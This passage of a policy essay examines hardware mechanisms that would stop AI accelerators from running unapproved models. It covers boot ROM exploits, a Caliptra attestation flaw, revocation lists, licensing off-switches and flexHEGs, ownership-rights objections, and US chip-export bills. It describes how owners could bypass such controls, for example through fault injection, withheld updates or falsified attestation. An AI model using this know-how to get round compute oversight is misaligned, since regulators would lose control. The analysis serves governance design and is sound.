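The Xbox One lasted much longer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes a boot ROM with only about 19 kilobytes of heavily reviewed code, which checked two signatures and varied its timing to frustrate attackers. Years after the console's release, Microsoft's engineers still called it their company's most secure product, according to TechSpot. In March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he could get past the ROM by fault injection, physically disturbing a chip so that it executes instructions wrongly. A mathematical proof that the ROM's code never skips a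 signature check would not have prevented this, because such a proof assumes that the processor executes the code correctly. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived, Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026) notes that the method doesn't work on the later Xbox One S and X.

Replacing old chips with new ones removes known flaws but can introduce others. A 2019 exploit called checkm8 affected iPhones from the 4S to the X, and MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* describes it as the last public exploit of its kind before 2026. The next chip, the A12, didn't have that flaw but had another. The security firm Paradigm Shift published a working exploit for it on 18 June 2026, according to Paganini's *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*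 reports that the A14 and later chips aren't vulnerable to this attack, and that it doesn't directly compromise the phone's separate Secure Enclave processor.

The commenter who held up Apple's processors as a model for GPUs said nobody had published a way around the restrictions on a recent iPhone. The June exploit doesn't refute this, since it affects phones from 2018 and 2019, but it shows that the boot ROM in those phones lasted only seven or eight years before someone publicly broke it.

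Qualcomm's flaw affects far more kinds of equipment. *KLCERT-25-012* (2026), an advisory from the security company Kaspersky's ICS CERT, lists all versions of seven chip series, which are used in budget phones, car control units, medical monitors and payment terminals. Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) says repairing existing devices is "fundamentally impossible". Kaspersky told Qualcomm about the flaw in March 2025 and published it 13 months later. With no repair available, the delay could only give people time to take precautions.

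### When the owner is the attacker

All four attacks require possession of the device, so they are a minor worry for a company protecting its own locked server room. Kaspersky (2026) warns mainly about repair shops, suppliers and unattended phones, and advises controlling physical access.

That advice doesn't help if the machine's owner is the person the check is meant to stop. The owner of a data centre has possession of every chip in it, along with technicians, tools and as much time as the work takes. The Xbox One is a closer comparison than a phone, because Microsoft designed it to resist the people who bought it. Kaspersky could not confirm that malicious code on the Qualcomm chips would survive a complete loss of power. If it would not, that limits a spy who has the phone for only five minutes, but an owner could repeat the attack after every restart.

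The Xbox attack has to be repeated on each console, and modifying thousands of accelerators would be expensive and hard to hide from staff or inspectors. That would be an obstacle to training a large model in secret, but much less of an obstacle to running one. A 140-gigabyte model fits in the memory of two 80-gigabyte accelerators, so an owner might need to modify only two.

If many devices share a secret, compromising one device can be enough to compromise them all. MITRE's *TID-220* cites the Siemens S7-1500 family of industrial controllers, which all contained the same cryptographic material. An attacker could therefore take the security chip from one controller and use it to prepare altered firmware for the others. A gate for AI models should give each accelerator its own secret keys, so that someone who extracts a key can impersonate only that accelerator, and outside verifiers can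 stop trusting that accelerator.

A flaw also matters less if nobody finds it until the chip has lost most of its value. Companies often write off AI accelerators over about five or six years, and the Xbox One's ROM lasted more than twice that long. But these survival times reflect only public discoveries. Temkin had planned to withhold the details of the Switch flaw until June 2018, but released them in April because another group had already made the flaw public. Someone who broke an accelerator to run forbidden models would have strong reason to keep the flaw secret.

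### Caliptra, a shared root of trust

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data centre chips, including processors, accelerators and storage drives. Manufacturers build it into a larger chip as a separate block with its own small processor, boot ROM and cryptographic circuits. According to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia set up the project in 2022, and it has been widely adopted in secure devices since version 1.0. Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm worked with Microsoft on a version 2.1 feature that manages the keys of encrypted storage drives.

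The complete block has about 1.64 million logic gates, most of which do cryptography or handle keys. At roughly four transistors per gate, it has under 7 million transistors, compared with 53 billion in Taalas's HC1, the chip with a language model wired into it. Chip space is therefore no obstacle to putting a root of trust in every accelerator.

Caliptra checks firmware, not AI models. It matters for a model gate because it could be the first link in the chain of trust inside an accelerator, and any later check of the weights would depend on that chain. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification from the industry group that hosts the code, describes two modes. In passive mode, other parts of the chip control the start-up, and Caliptra records their measurements and signs reports about them. In subsystem mode, added in version 2, Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip and enforces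 secure boot itself.

Caliptra's designers expected attacks like the one on the Xbox. Their threat model includes attackers who disturb the voltage, aim electromagnetic pulses at the chip or pour liquid nitrogen over it. Caliptra's defences include making critical decisions more than once and monitoring the chip's physical environment. The threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package and probe the silicon. Excluding them may be reasonable for a cloud company protecting its customers, but a government trying to restrict what a wealthy owner does with its chips might have to consider them too.

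Under the specification, manufacturers should use the project's code unmodified. Bryankel argues that this consistency lets everyone concentrate on strengthening one design, and that publishing the code and test results lets outsiders verify the security claims. But a mistake in the ROM can then end up in chips from several competing companies.

### The flaw of August 2026

*CVE-2026-11835 Detail*, which the US standards agency NIST published on 3 August 2026, describes such a mistake in Caliptra's ROM. A check-to-use gap meant that firmware could change after the ROM had verified it and before the ROM loaded it.

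The flaw affects firmware updates in subsystem mode. Another processor on the same chip, which runs the manufacturer's control firmware, gives Caliptra the new firmware's memory address. The ROM should have checked that this address was the designated one, but it didn't. The new firmware could therefore be in memory where the other processor could still change it.

Attestation didn't reveal the substitution. If A is the approved firmware and B is an altered version, the ROM could verify A, start B, and go on reporting

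H(A)

to anyone who asked. The report's signature would be valid and its hash would be on the verifier's list.

This matters for the many proposals that use attestation where a machine can't be made to refuse. Here, the check and the report failed together because both depended on the same ROM. Suppose an accelerator's approved firmware refuses unsigned models, but the accelerator is running altered firmware that accepts them. The owner of a secret model who asked for a report before releasing the key to the weights would see nothing wrong.

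The maintainers rated the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.6 out of 10, largely because an attacker must first compromise the control firmware. That firmware has its own protections, so the attacker would need a second flaw. Still, this requirement is less reassuring in a root of trust than elsewhere. Caliptra's threat model explicitly includes attacks through the chip's other firmware, and withstanding them is one of the main reasons to have a separate ROM.

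It is less clear whether ROM version 2.1.1 is affected. NIST's description covers versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, repeats that range in its text but lists 2.1.1 as the version that fixes the flaw. A manufacturer should consult the maintainers' advisory, GHSA-49mm-5gq5-v97f, before relying on 2.1.1.

A corrected ROM helps only chips that haven't been made yet. A chip with the flawed version will keep it, although the manufacturer could reduce the risk by protecting the exposed memory and tightening the control firmware, if the chip's design allows it. Few chips with the flaw probably exist, because Microsoft announced Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025 and new designs usually take a year or more to reach customers.

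Code outside the ROM is much easier to repair, as another flaw from 2026 shows. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* describes a mistake in Caliptra's updatable firmware that let new control firmware bypass verification during a live update. This flaw had a severity score of 7.2, higher than the ROM flaw's, but manufacturers could correct it with a software update. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* describes a much milder ROM flaw, in which permission to debug one device could also work on others that shared the same unlocking key.

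Caliptra had more outside scrutiny than most boot code gets. Two consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days testing its ROM and firmware, and by 13 October 2023 the project had correctly fixed everything in their report. Bryankel says outside companies also carry out formal verification. But the mistake was in subsystem mode, which the project added after the 2023 audit, so the audit couldn't have found it.

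### A small verifier and an updatable list

Since any code in a ROM may be wrong forever, engineers usually try to put very little there. The ROM verifies a second program and starts it, and everything likely to change belongs in that second program or in files that it reads. The ROM specification from the CHIPS Alliance shows how this works in Caliptra:

1. The firmware arrives with a list of the manufacturer's public keys. The ROM hashes the list and compares the result with a 384-bit hash in the chip's fuses.
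2. The ROM reads another set of fuses to see whether the manufacturer has revoked the key that signed this firmware.
3. It verifies the signatures on a short header. The header contains the hash of a table that lists a hash for each firmware file, much like the manifest in the OpenSSF format.
4. It compares the firmware's security version number with the minimum in the fuses and rejects anything older.
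5. It starts the first updatable program.

The key's hash is in fuses so that different manufacturers can use the same ROM with their own keys. Fuses also allow limited changes later, because blowing one permanently changes a bit from 0 to 1. Caliptra has four revocation fuses for one type of key. If a thief steals the first private key, the manufacturer can sign new firmware with the second and have the chip blow the first key's fuse. It can do this three times and still have a key left, but it can never add a fifth key, because that would change the hash of the key list.

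A list of approved AI models fits this design well. A ROM needs only the approver's public key to accept new models, but the key doesn't let it stop accepting an old one. The old model's signature stays valid even after somebody discovers that the model helps people make nerve agents. To withdraw approval, the machine needs information that didn't exist when the factory made the chip.

Suppose the approver signs a numbered list, and the machine has a counter c that can only go up. The machine accepts list L if

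V(L) AND number(L) ≥ c

List 7 contains the approved models A, B and C. When B turns out to be dangerous, the approver signs list 8, which drops B and adds a new model, D. The machine installs list 8 and raises c from 7 to 8. If the owner later puts list 7 back, its signature is still valid, but the machine rejects the list because 7 is less than c.

Fuses would limit how often the counter could rise. Caliptra has 128 for its firmware version. If a model list used the same number and each increase blew one fuse, weekly increases would exhaust them in about two and a half years. The approver could make them last longer by raising the counter only when a model has to come off the list. Additions would not need an increase, because an owner who restored the list from before an addition would only lose access to the newest models. Caliptra similarly separates a firmware release number from a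 security version number. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* says that the security version number goes up as needed when a release fixes a security-critical problem.

The complete arrangement would look like this:

| Part | Location | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Program that verifies signatures | Boot ROM | It can't |
| Hash of the approver's public keys | Fuses | It can't after manufacture |
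| Revoked keys and the minimum list number | Fuses | In one direction, a limited number of times |
| Program that checks model weights | Signed firmware | By a signed update |
| List of approved models | Signed file | By a signed update, as often as necessary |

Caliptra also has a fuse that disables the version check. A manufacturer building a check meant to restrict owners would have to make sure that no owner could blow that fuse.

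The counter prevents an owner from going back to an old list, but not from staying on one. An owner who likes model B can disconnect the machine from the network and never install list 8, so c remains at 7 and B continues to run. Avoiding updates this way also keeps a stolen signing key valid. The CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification acknowledges the general problem, saying that a physical attacker can "trivially nullify" update and recovery functions wherever they are placed.

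### Keys and certificates that expire

An approval that expires unless renewed would put pressure on such an owner. Digital certificates already have expiry dates, and the best-known ones in secure boot expired in 2026.

Windows PCs divide the work much as the proposed gate does. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a hierarchy of keys. A platform key, usually belonging to the PC's manufacturer, sits at the top, and the keys below it authorise changes to two lists, one of permitted signers and software and one of forbidden ones. The firmware checks both lists before starting anything, and Microsoft can add newly discovered dangers to the forbidden list without replacing the firmware.

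Microsoft issued the original certificates in 2011. According to a notice on the site of the IT firm itelio, two of them expire in June 2026, including the one that authorises changes to the lists, and the one that covers Windows itself expires in October 2026. Windows Central's *Microsoft just issued a Secure Boot warning for 2026* says no Secure Boot certificates had expired before. The certificates are in memory that authorised updates can change, so Microsoft could automatically send most PCs a replacement set dated 2023. Some PCs also needed new firmware from their manufacturers. If the 2011 certificates had been in a strict boot ROM, no PC could have accepted the new set.

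A PC that missed the update "will still start and operate normally", according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), though Windows Central adds that it enters a "degraded security state". Letting it start is sensible for a home computer, since few people would accept a laptop that refused to start because a certificate was 15 years old. On an AI server, the same choice would let an owner ignore the expiry date and run a withdrawn model for as long as the hardware lasted.

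Signature methods can also become obsolete. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key in most signature schemes now in use, and an attacker could then forge approvals for any model. Caliptra's ROM therefore checks both a conventional signature and a second one designed to resist quantum computers, so an attacker would have to break both. Manufacturers can't add another method to older boot ROMs that support only a conventional one, even if they issue new keys.

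A stricter gate could refuse to run any model once its list was more than, say, 90 days old. The machine would need to get the date from a source the owner couldn't control, because anyone can set back an ordinary clock or leave a machine without power. The machine could send the approver a random number, as in attestation, and wait for a signed reply containing that number and the date.

That would deal with the owner who stays on list 7, as long as the chip itself remains unbroken, but it would also make every machine depend on regular contact with the approver. A hospital would lose a safe model if the network failed for three months, or if the approver went out of business and nobody else held the key.

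## Who approves models, and whether all capable hardware can be covered

An approver who can stop a hospital's model by failing to renew a list has a lot of power over the hospital. The cryptography doesn't limit that power, because a list signed for a bribe passes the same check as one signed after months of testing. The check enforces the key holder's judgement, so the choice of key holder matters as much as the quality of the chip.

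### Candidates for the signing key

The chipmaker would be the simplest choice to approve models, since it already signs its chips' firmware. But it has no special knowledge of which models are dangerous, and its commercial interests could influence its decisions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought gaming GPUs in bulk to train AI, against Nvidia's terms of service, and suggests that chip companies might welcome hardware checks as a way to enforce such terms. Customers might therefore prefer that someone else hold the signing key.

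A model's developer knows it best, but would be approving its own product. If every developer signs its own models, whoever decides which developers' keys the machine accepts becomes the real approver.

The machine's owner could also hold the key. Many PCs already let owners install their own secure-boot keys. Owner-held keys work well for a company that wants to keep intruders from swapping its models, but they can't stop the company from running whatever it likes.

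O'Gara and colleagues would give governments the main role in oversight, because competition may push companies to release models without adequate checks. They also warn that badly designed hardware controls could help governments spy on people and suppress legitimate activities. A government that trusts its own regulator may not want a foreign regulator to decide which models its hospitals and armies can use.

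Several parties could share the job of approving models, with each approval needing signatures from at least k of n members. If any three of five members can approve, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that thieves get three or more is about 1 in 100,000. If each member is independently unreachable 10% of the time, approvals stall about 0.9% of the time. Requiring all five signatures would cut the chance of thieves getting enough keys to 1 in 10 billion, but approvals would stall 41% of the time. Real members are less independent, since allied governments may vote together and all five might store their keys in the same faulty device.

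A boot ROM could hold five public keys and count valid signatures, but then nobody could replace a member. With a threshold signature, the members instead hold shares of a single private key and use them to produce one ordinary signature, which the ROM checks with one public key. They can issue new shares when the membership changes, without altering the chip. However, three former members who had kept their old shares could still sign together.

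### A licence for the chip

The most detailed proposal for using such a key puts it in the same kind of memory as a strict boot ROM. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator. Every block controls some minor but essential circuit, such as a switch that sends data left or right. The block's public key is in mask ROM. Each block works like this:

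1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the circuit it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number from electrical noise. The chip's owner sends this number to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs the number with the private key. The signed result is a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with its public key, and checks that the licence is for the number it has just generated.
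5. If both checks succeed, the block raises its allowance by a fixed amount.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops until another licence arrives.

The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, all renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 × 10^13 numbers. The chance that a new number matches an old one is then

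3.65 × 10^13 ÷ 2^128 ≈ 10^−25.

The allowance counts operations instead of days, so the block doesn't need a tamper-proof clock. If a circuit performs a billion operations a second, a licence for 8.64 × 10^13 operations lasts one day of continuous use, and an idle chip uses none of it. The authoriser can disable a chip by no longer issuing licences for it, so it doesn't need to send an "off" signal, which might not reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room.

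A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would add at most 400 million, or about 0.5%, to the 80 billion in a chip like Nvidia's H100. Someone who disturbed the chip's voltage, as Gaasedelen did with the Xbox One, would have to defeat thousands of separate checks without breaking the circuits they control. The blocks also contain no secret keys to steal.

Thousands of identical blocks would all share any design mistake, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs. One design uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret random bits, and each monthly licence must include 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper knows at most half the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. Trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations would take roughly a year at one guess a second.

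Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. That would hinder secret training much more than running a finished model, which may need only two chips. The paper does not settle who would decide on licences, though it mentions national regulators and countries that have signed a treaty. It recommends that several parties control the key and keep backups in different places, because the chips would permanently stop working if every copy were lost.

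The licence for this off-switch permits a chip to do a certain amount of arithmetic but doesn't specify a model, so a licensed chip would run any weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way to tie licences to the models being run, in which an owner gets the next licence only after auditors have seen evidence that the chip's recent use followed the rules. An owner who ran a forbidden model could be denied the next licence, but only after the model had run.

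### A processor that checks the workload

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would check what the accelerator is doing. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof case with a second, open-source processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving would pass through that processor, which could block or encrypt them. If someone tried to open the case, it would erase its secrets and blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

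The second processor's rules would be software. They could restrict the workload by capping the total arithmetic in a training run, requiring a licence for very large computations, or making developers include standard safety tests in training. A rule could also require the accelerator to encrypt a model's weights before releasing them, so that only other flexHEG devices could run the model. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests exporting such chips with models that run only on them. Like other kinds of key release, this approach works only for models whose weights are kept secret.

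In principle, somebody could add a rule that only approved weights may enter. Like accelerators, the second processor would then have trouble distinguishing weights from other arrays of numbers, unless owners had to declare what each array was for.

Every new set of rules would need signatures from k of n authorised parties. The chip could stop working unless it received an update about every three months, which would keep owners from staying on old rules. Petrie and colleagues recognised that this would let the signatories impose increasingly harsh rules, and so suggested that owners could always return to a permanent basic set, perhaps one that only limits how many chips can work together.

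Letting owners return to the basic rules protects them, but it would weaken a check on which models can run. An owner who disliked the list of approved models could go back to those rules and run any model small enough for the permitted number of chips. According to the 2025 report, an update could also change the conditions for accepting later updates. The first group of signatories could therefore admit new members or make itself very hard to replace.

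Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of this could work, but not that it could be secure enough at a reasonable price. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally tolerate a 1% to 2% rise in costs, or 5% to satisfy a regulation. The 2024 team was building a prototype from standard parts for under $5,000 a unit that would not have all the security features. IFP estimates that a three-year research programme costing about $30 million could make the technology mature enough for industry to take over. IFP wants public funding because it doubts that companies will develop the technology unaided.

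O'Gara and colleagues compiled a longer list of unsolved problems at a workshop in August 2024. Tamper protection might have to withstand a national government. The checks must not leak a company's trade secrets and must work with many chip designs and network layouts. O'Gara and colleagues also consider licences that work offline, location checks, and ways to verify how many accelerators are connected. They present all of these as options that governments could later choose to use.

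### Chips that run only published weights

andrekramermsc, a blogger, has proposed a scheme called Verified Open Weights that gates the model itself. An advanced chip would compute a checksum of the weights and refuse to run them unless somebody had published them openly. Anyone who trained the model further would have to publish the changes too, and several parties, perhaps three, would have to verify continued training. The aim is to prevent companies and governments from developing powerful AI in secret, and the proposal doesn't claim to make the models safe.

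Publication is much easier to check than safety, but a chip can't check online whether a model has been published. Somebody would have to sign a record of the hashes of published models, and the chip would check that record. Whoever kept the record would still be an approver, but anyone could expose their mistakes by trying to download the file.

The rule would allow the roughly 7,000 models without safeguards that Casper counted on Hugging Face, since they are all public. It would stop a hospital from running a model that it had fine-tuned on patients' records and had good reason not to publish.

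One reader argued that secret models are often safer, because the companies that run them can watch how people use them. Anthropic, for example, detected a cyber-espionage campaign by analysing activity across many sessions. The attackers had split their work into harmless-looking tasks, so the model alone couldn't have identified their purpose. Another reader asked about the risk of letting everyone have the weights. The first reader's proposal, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, would have chips check for proof of safety instead of publication.

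The blogger replied that the scheme could start small, by confirming that a machine is running the published model it claims to run, which Tinfoil's service already does. The blogger also thought that "publicly accessible" doesn't have to mean equally accessible to everyone. But if some people couldn't get the weights, somebody would have to decide who could, which is the kind of central control the scheme was supposed to avoid.

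### Kill switches, backdoors and the owner's rights

Nvidia objected to built-in controls in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned it over alleged security risks in one of its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find such a control, and that one flaw could then affect every industry that relies on GPUs. He didn't object to features like remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use them, whereas a chip's owner would have no control over a switch wired into it.

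Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. It encrypted phone calls but gave officials a way to listen in. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could shut the officials out, because the chip used only a 16-bit checksum to check the data that officials needed. A user needed about 65,000 tries to find a false value that passed the check.

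Nvidia has a commercial interest here, since foreign customers are less likely to buy chips that Washington can disable. The company has also restricted its own customers. Its 2021 limiter slowed cryptocurrency mining on cards they had bought, and they couldn't turn it off. But Nvidia announced the limiter, and nobody could use it to shut down a card remotely.

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argued in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that a computer should obey its owner. He feared that machines with built-in checks would let companies and governments decide which programs people could run and which documents they could read, and he called the technology "treacherous computing".

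Stallman's movement has applied that principle narrowly. Version 3 of its main software licence (2007) requires anyone who sells a consumer device containing the software to supply whatever the buyer needs to install a modified version, including any signing keys. The rule doesn't apply to equipment made only for businesses, or to devices on which nobody at all can install a modified version, for example because the software is in ROM. So the licence would allow both an unchangeable boot ROM and a data-centre accelerator that blocked its owner's software, although Stallman's essay objects to such an accelerator.

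The writer Cory Doctorow argued in his 2011 talk *The Coming War on General Computation* that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. The closest approximation, he said, is a computer with hidden software that monitors its owner and overrides their commands. An approval check on a general-purpose accelerator has much the same problem, because a chip that can't recognise models must either require approval for every job or monitor every job.

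*Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever*, a newsletter article, also warns that if regulators or large customers start to require attestation, people could do approved AI work only on certified chips. A certified manufacturer's rivals would find that restriction hard to get around.

Supporters of flexHEGs have answers to some of this. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that outsiders can look for backdoors. The device would never contact anyone without its owner's permission, and it could run with no network connection. Owners could compile the updates themselves from published code. IFP argues that such hardware would reduce government intrusion, because a company could prove it had followed a rule without revealing its models or data.

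These answers deal fairly well with secret backdoors and surveillance. They don't satisfy someone who thinks owners should have final control over their machines, because the k of n parties who sign the rules are still outsiders. No design can satisfy that person and also restrain owners, since a gate that the owner can override protects only against thieves, hackers and dishonest suppliers. Stallman and Doctorow were mainly defending people with their own computers, and their argument is weaker for a company with 100,000 accelerators, whose models could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

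### Hardware outside the gate

A gate for companies like that could leave most of the world's computers unaffected. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies essential machinery. If those companies' governments agreed, most new accelerators could have a gate.

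Accelerators already in use would not be covered. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to their leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If work began in January 2027, the changeover would end between late 2030 and late 2034. The estimate applies only to developing new models, and an old accelerator can keep running finished ones until it breaks.

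Adding a gate to existing machines would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a checking device into a spare slot or replacing the network card. A firmware update could make some existing chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. All of these methods need the owner's cooperation, and the owners it is most important to cover would be the least willing to cooperate.

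Other countries make chips too, including China, where Huawei sells its own accelerators. A gate that made American chips less attractive would help Huawei sell more. A treaty could cover both countries' chips and might not need a gate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) analysed several possible agreements, using pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and concluded that countries could verify some of them with existing hardware. Verification would give each country evidence about what the others were doing, but it wouldn't physically stop them from breaking the agreement.

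Ordinary computers are probably the largest gap. To produce a token, a machine has to read every weight that the model uses for it, so its memory sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ gigabytes read per token.

A desktop computer with a memory speed of 80 gigabytes a second can therefore run a 70-billion-weight model, stored at 4 bits per weight, at no more than 2.3 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. An 8-billion-weight model could reach 20 tokens a second. Some large models run faster than others of their size because they use only part of their weights for each token. GPT-oss 120B uses about 5 billion of its 120 billion weights, or about 2.6 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so the same desktop could in theory produce about 30 tokens a second if it had enough memory to hold the model.

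No plausible law would put a gate in every desktop. O'Gara and colleagues would concentrate on the most advanced AI anyway, since only a few companies can afford to develop it and its misuse could do the most harm. But running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A gate on data-centre accelerators would therefore do more to limit how many copies of a forbidden model someone could run, and how fast, than to stop them running it at all. That limit would seriously hinder someone who wants thousands of AI agents to attack computer networks, but hardly affect someone who wants a single set of instructions for a weapon and can wait an hour for it.

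### The law in December 2026

US Representative Bill Foster has proposed something close to a boot gate, though for chips rather than models. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, wanted rules to track exported AI chips and rules to prevent chips from booting if they weren't properly licensed under export controls.

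The Chip Security Act, which Foster and others introduced in May 2025, concentrated on tracking. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the Act was meant to keep American chips out of unauthorised regions. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a signal and times the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone has copied the chip's secret key to another machine.

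The industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether this is practical. Dorsey says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

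The bill has grown weaker. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original with the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The deadline for requiring the first security measures moved from 180 days to a year, and better measures might not be compulsory for about four years. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the inspections are only "periodic". If owners can predict a visit, they can move the evidence beforehand.

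In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would allow the rules to require reports of missing or altered chips, whereas the March version made this requirement compulsory. The amendment states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, or a location check that would need physical changes to the hardware. Inspections, or a reliable company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, can replace a location check.

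Huizenga's text would also fall far short of full coverage. It exempts ordinary processors, chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, and every chip inside the United States. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much and there were enough foreign chips outside the rules.

By mid-July, the Senate's version of the defence bill was due to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries for 18 months. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

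The bills gained support in the autumn. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported on 13 November that the House Speaker saw a growing consensus for limits on exports to China after a spy scandal involving Nvidia. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described Congress as still considering the matter. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed that day to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval needed to include them, but Congress had not yet published the final text, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

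Banning chip sales to China works against a worldwide gate, because Chinese data centres won't get an American gate if China can't buy the chips that contain it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could instead let companies sell to more countries. Huizenga's amendment leaves room for this, since the Commerce Secretary would consider whether to relax export rules for chips with security measures.

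None of the three bills in the July package would make a chip check which model it runs. They concern where chips go, who can buy them and who can make them, so a chip that passed every inspection could still load any weights its owner chose. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require hardware to refuse a model that fails.
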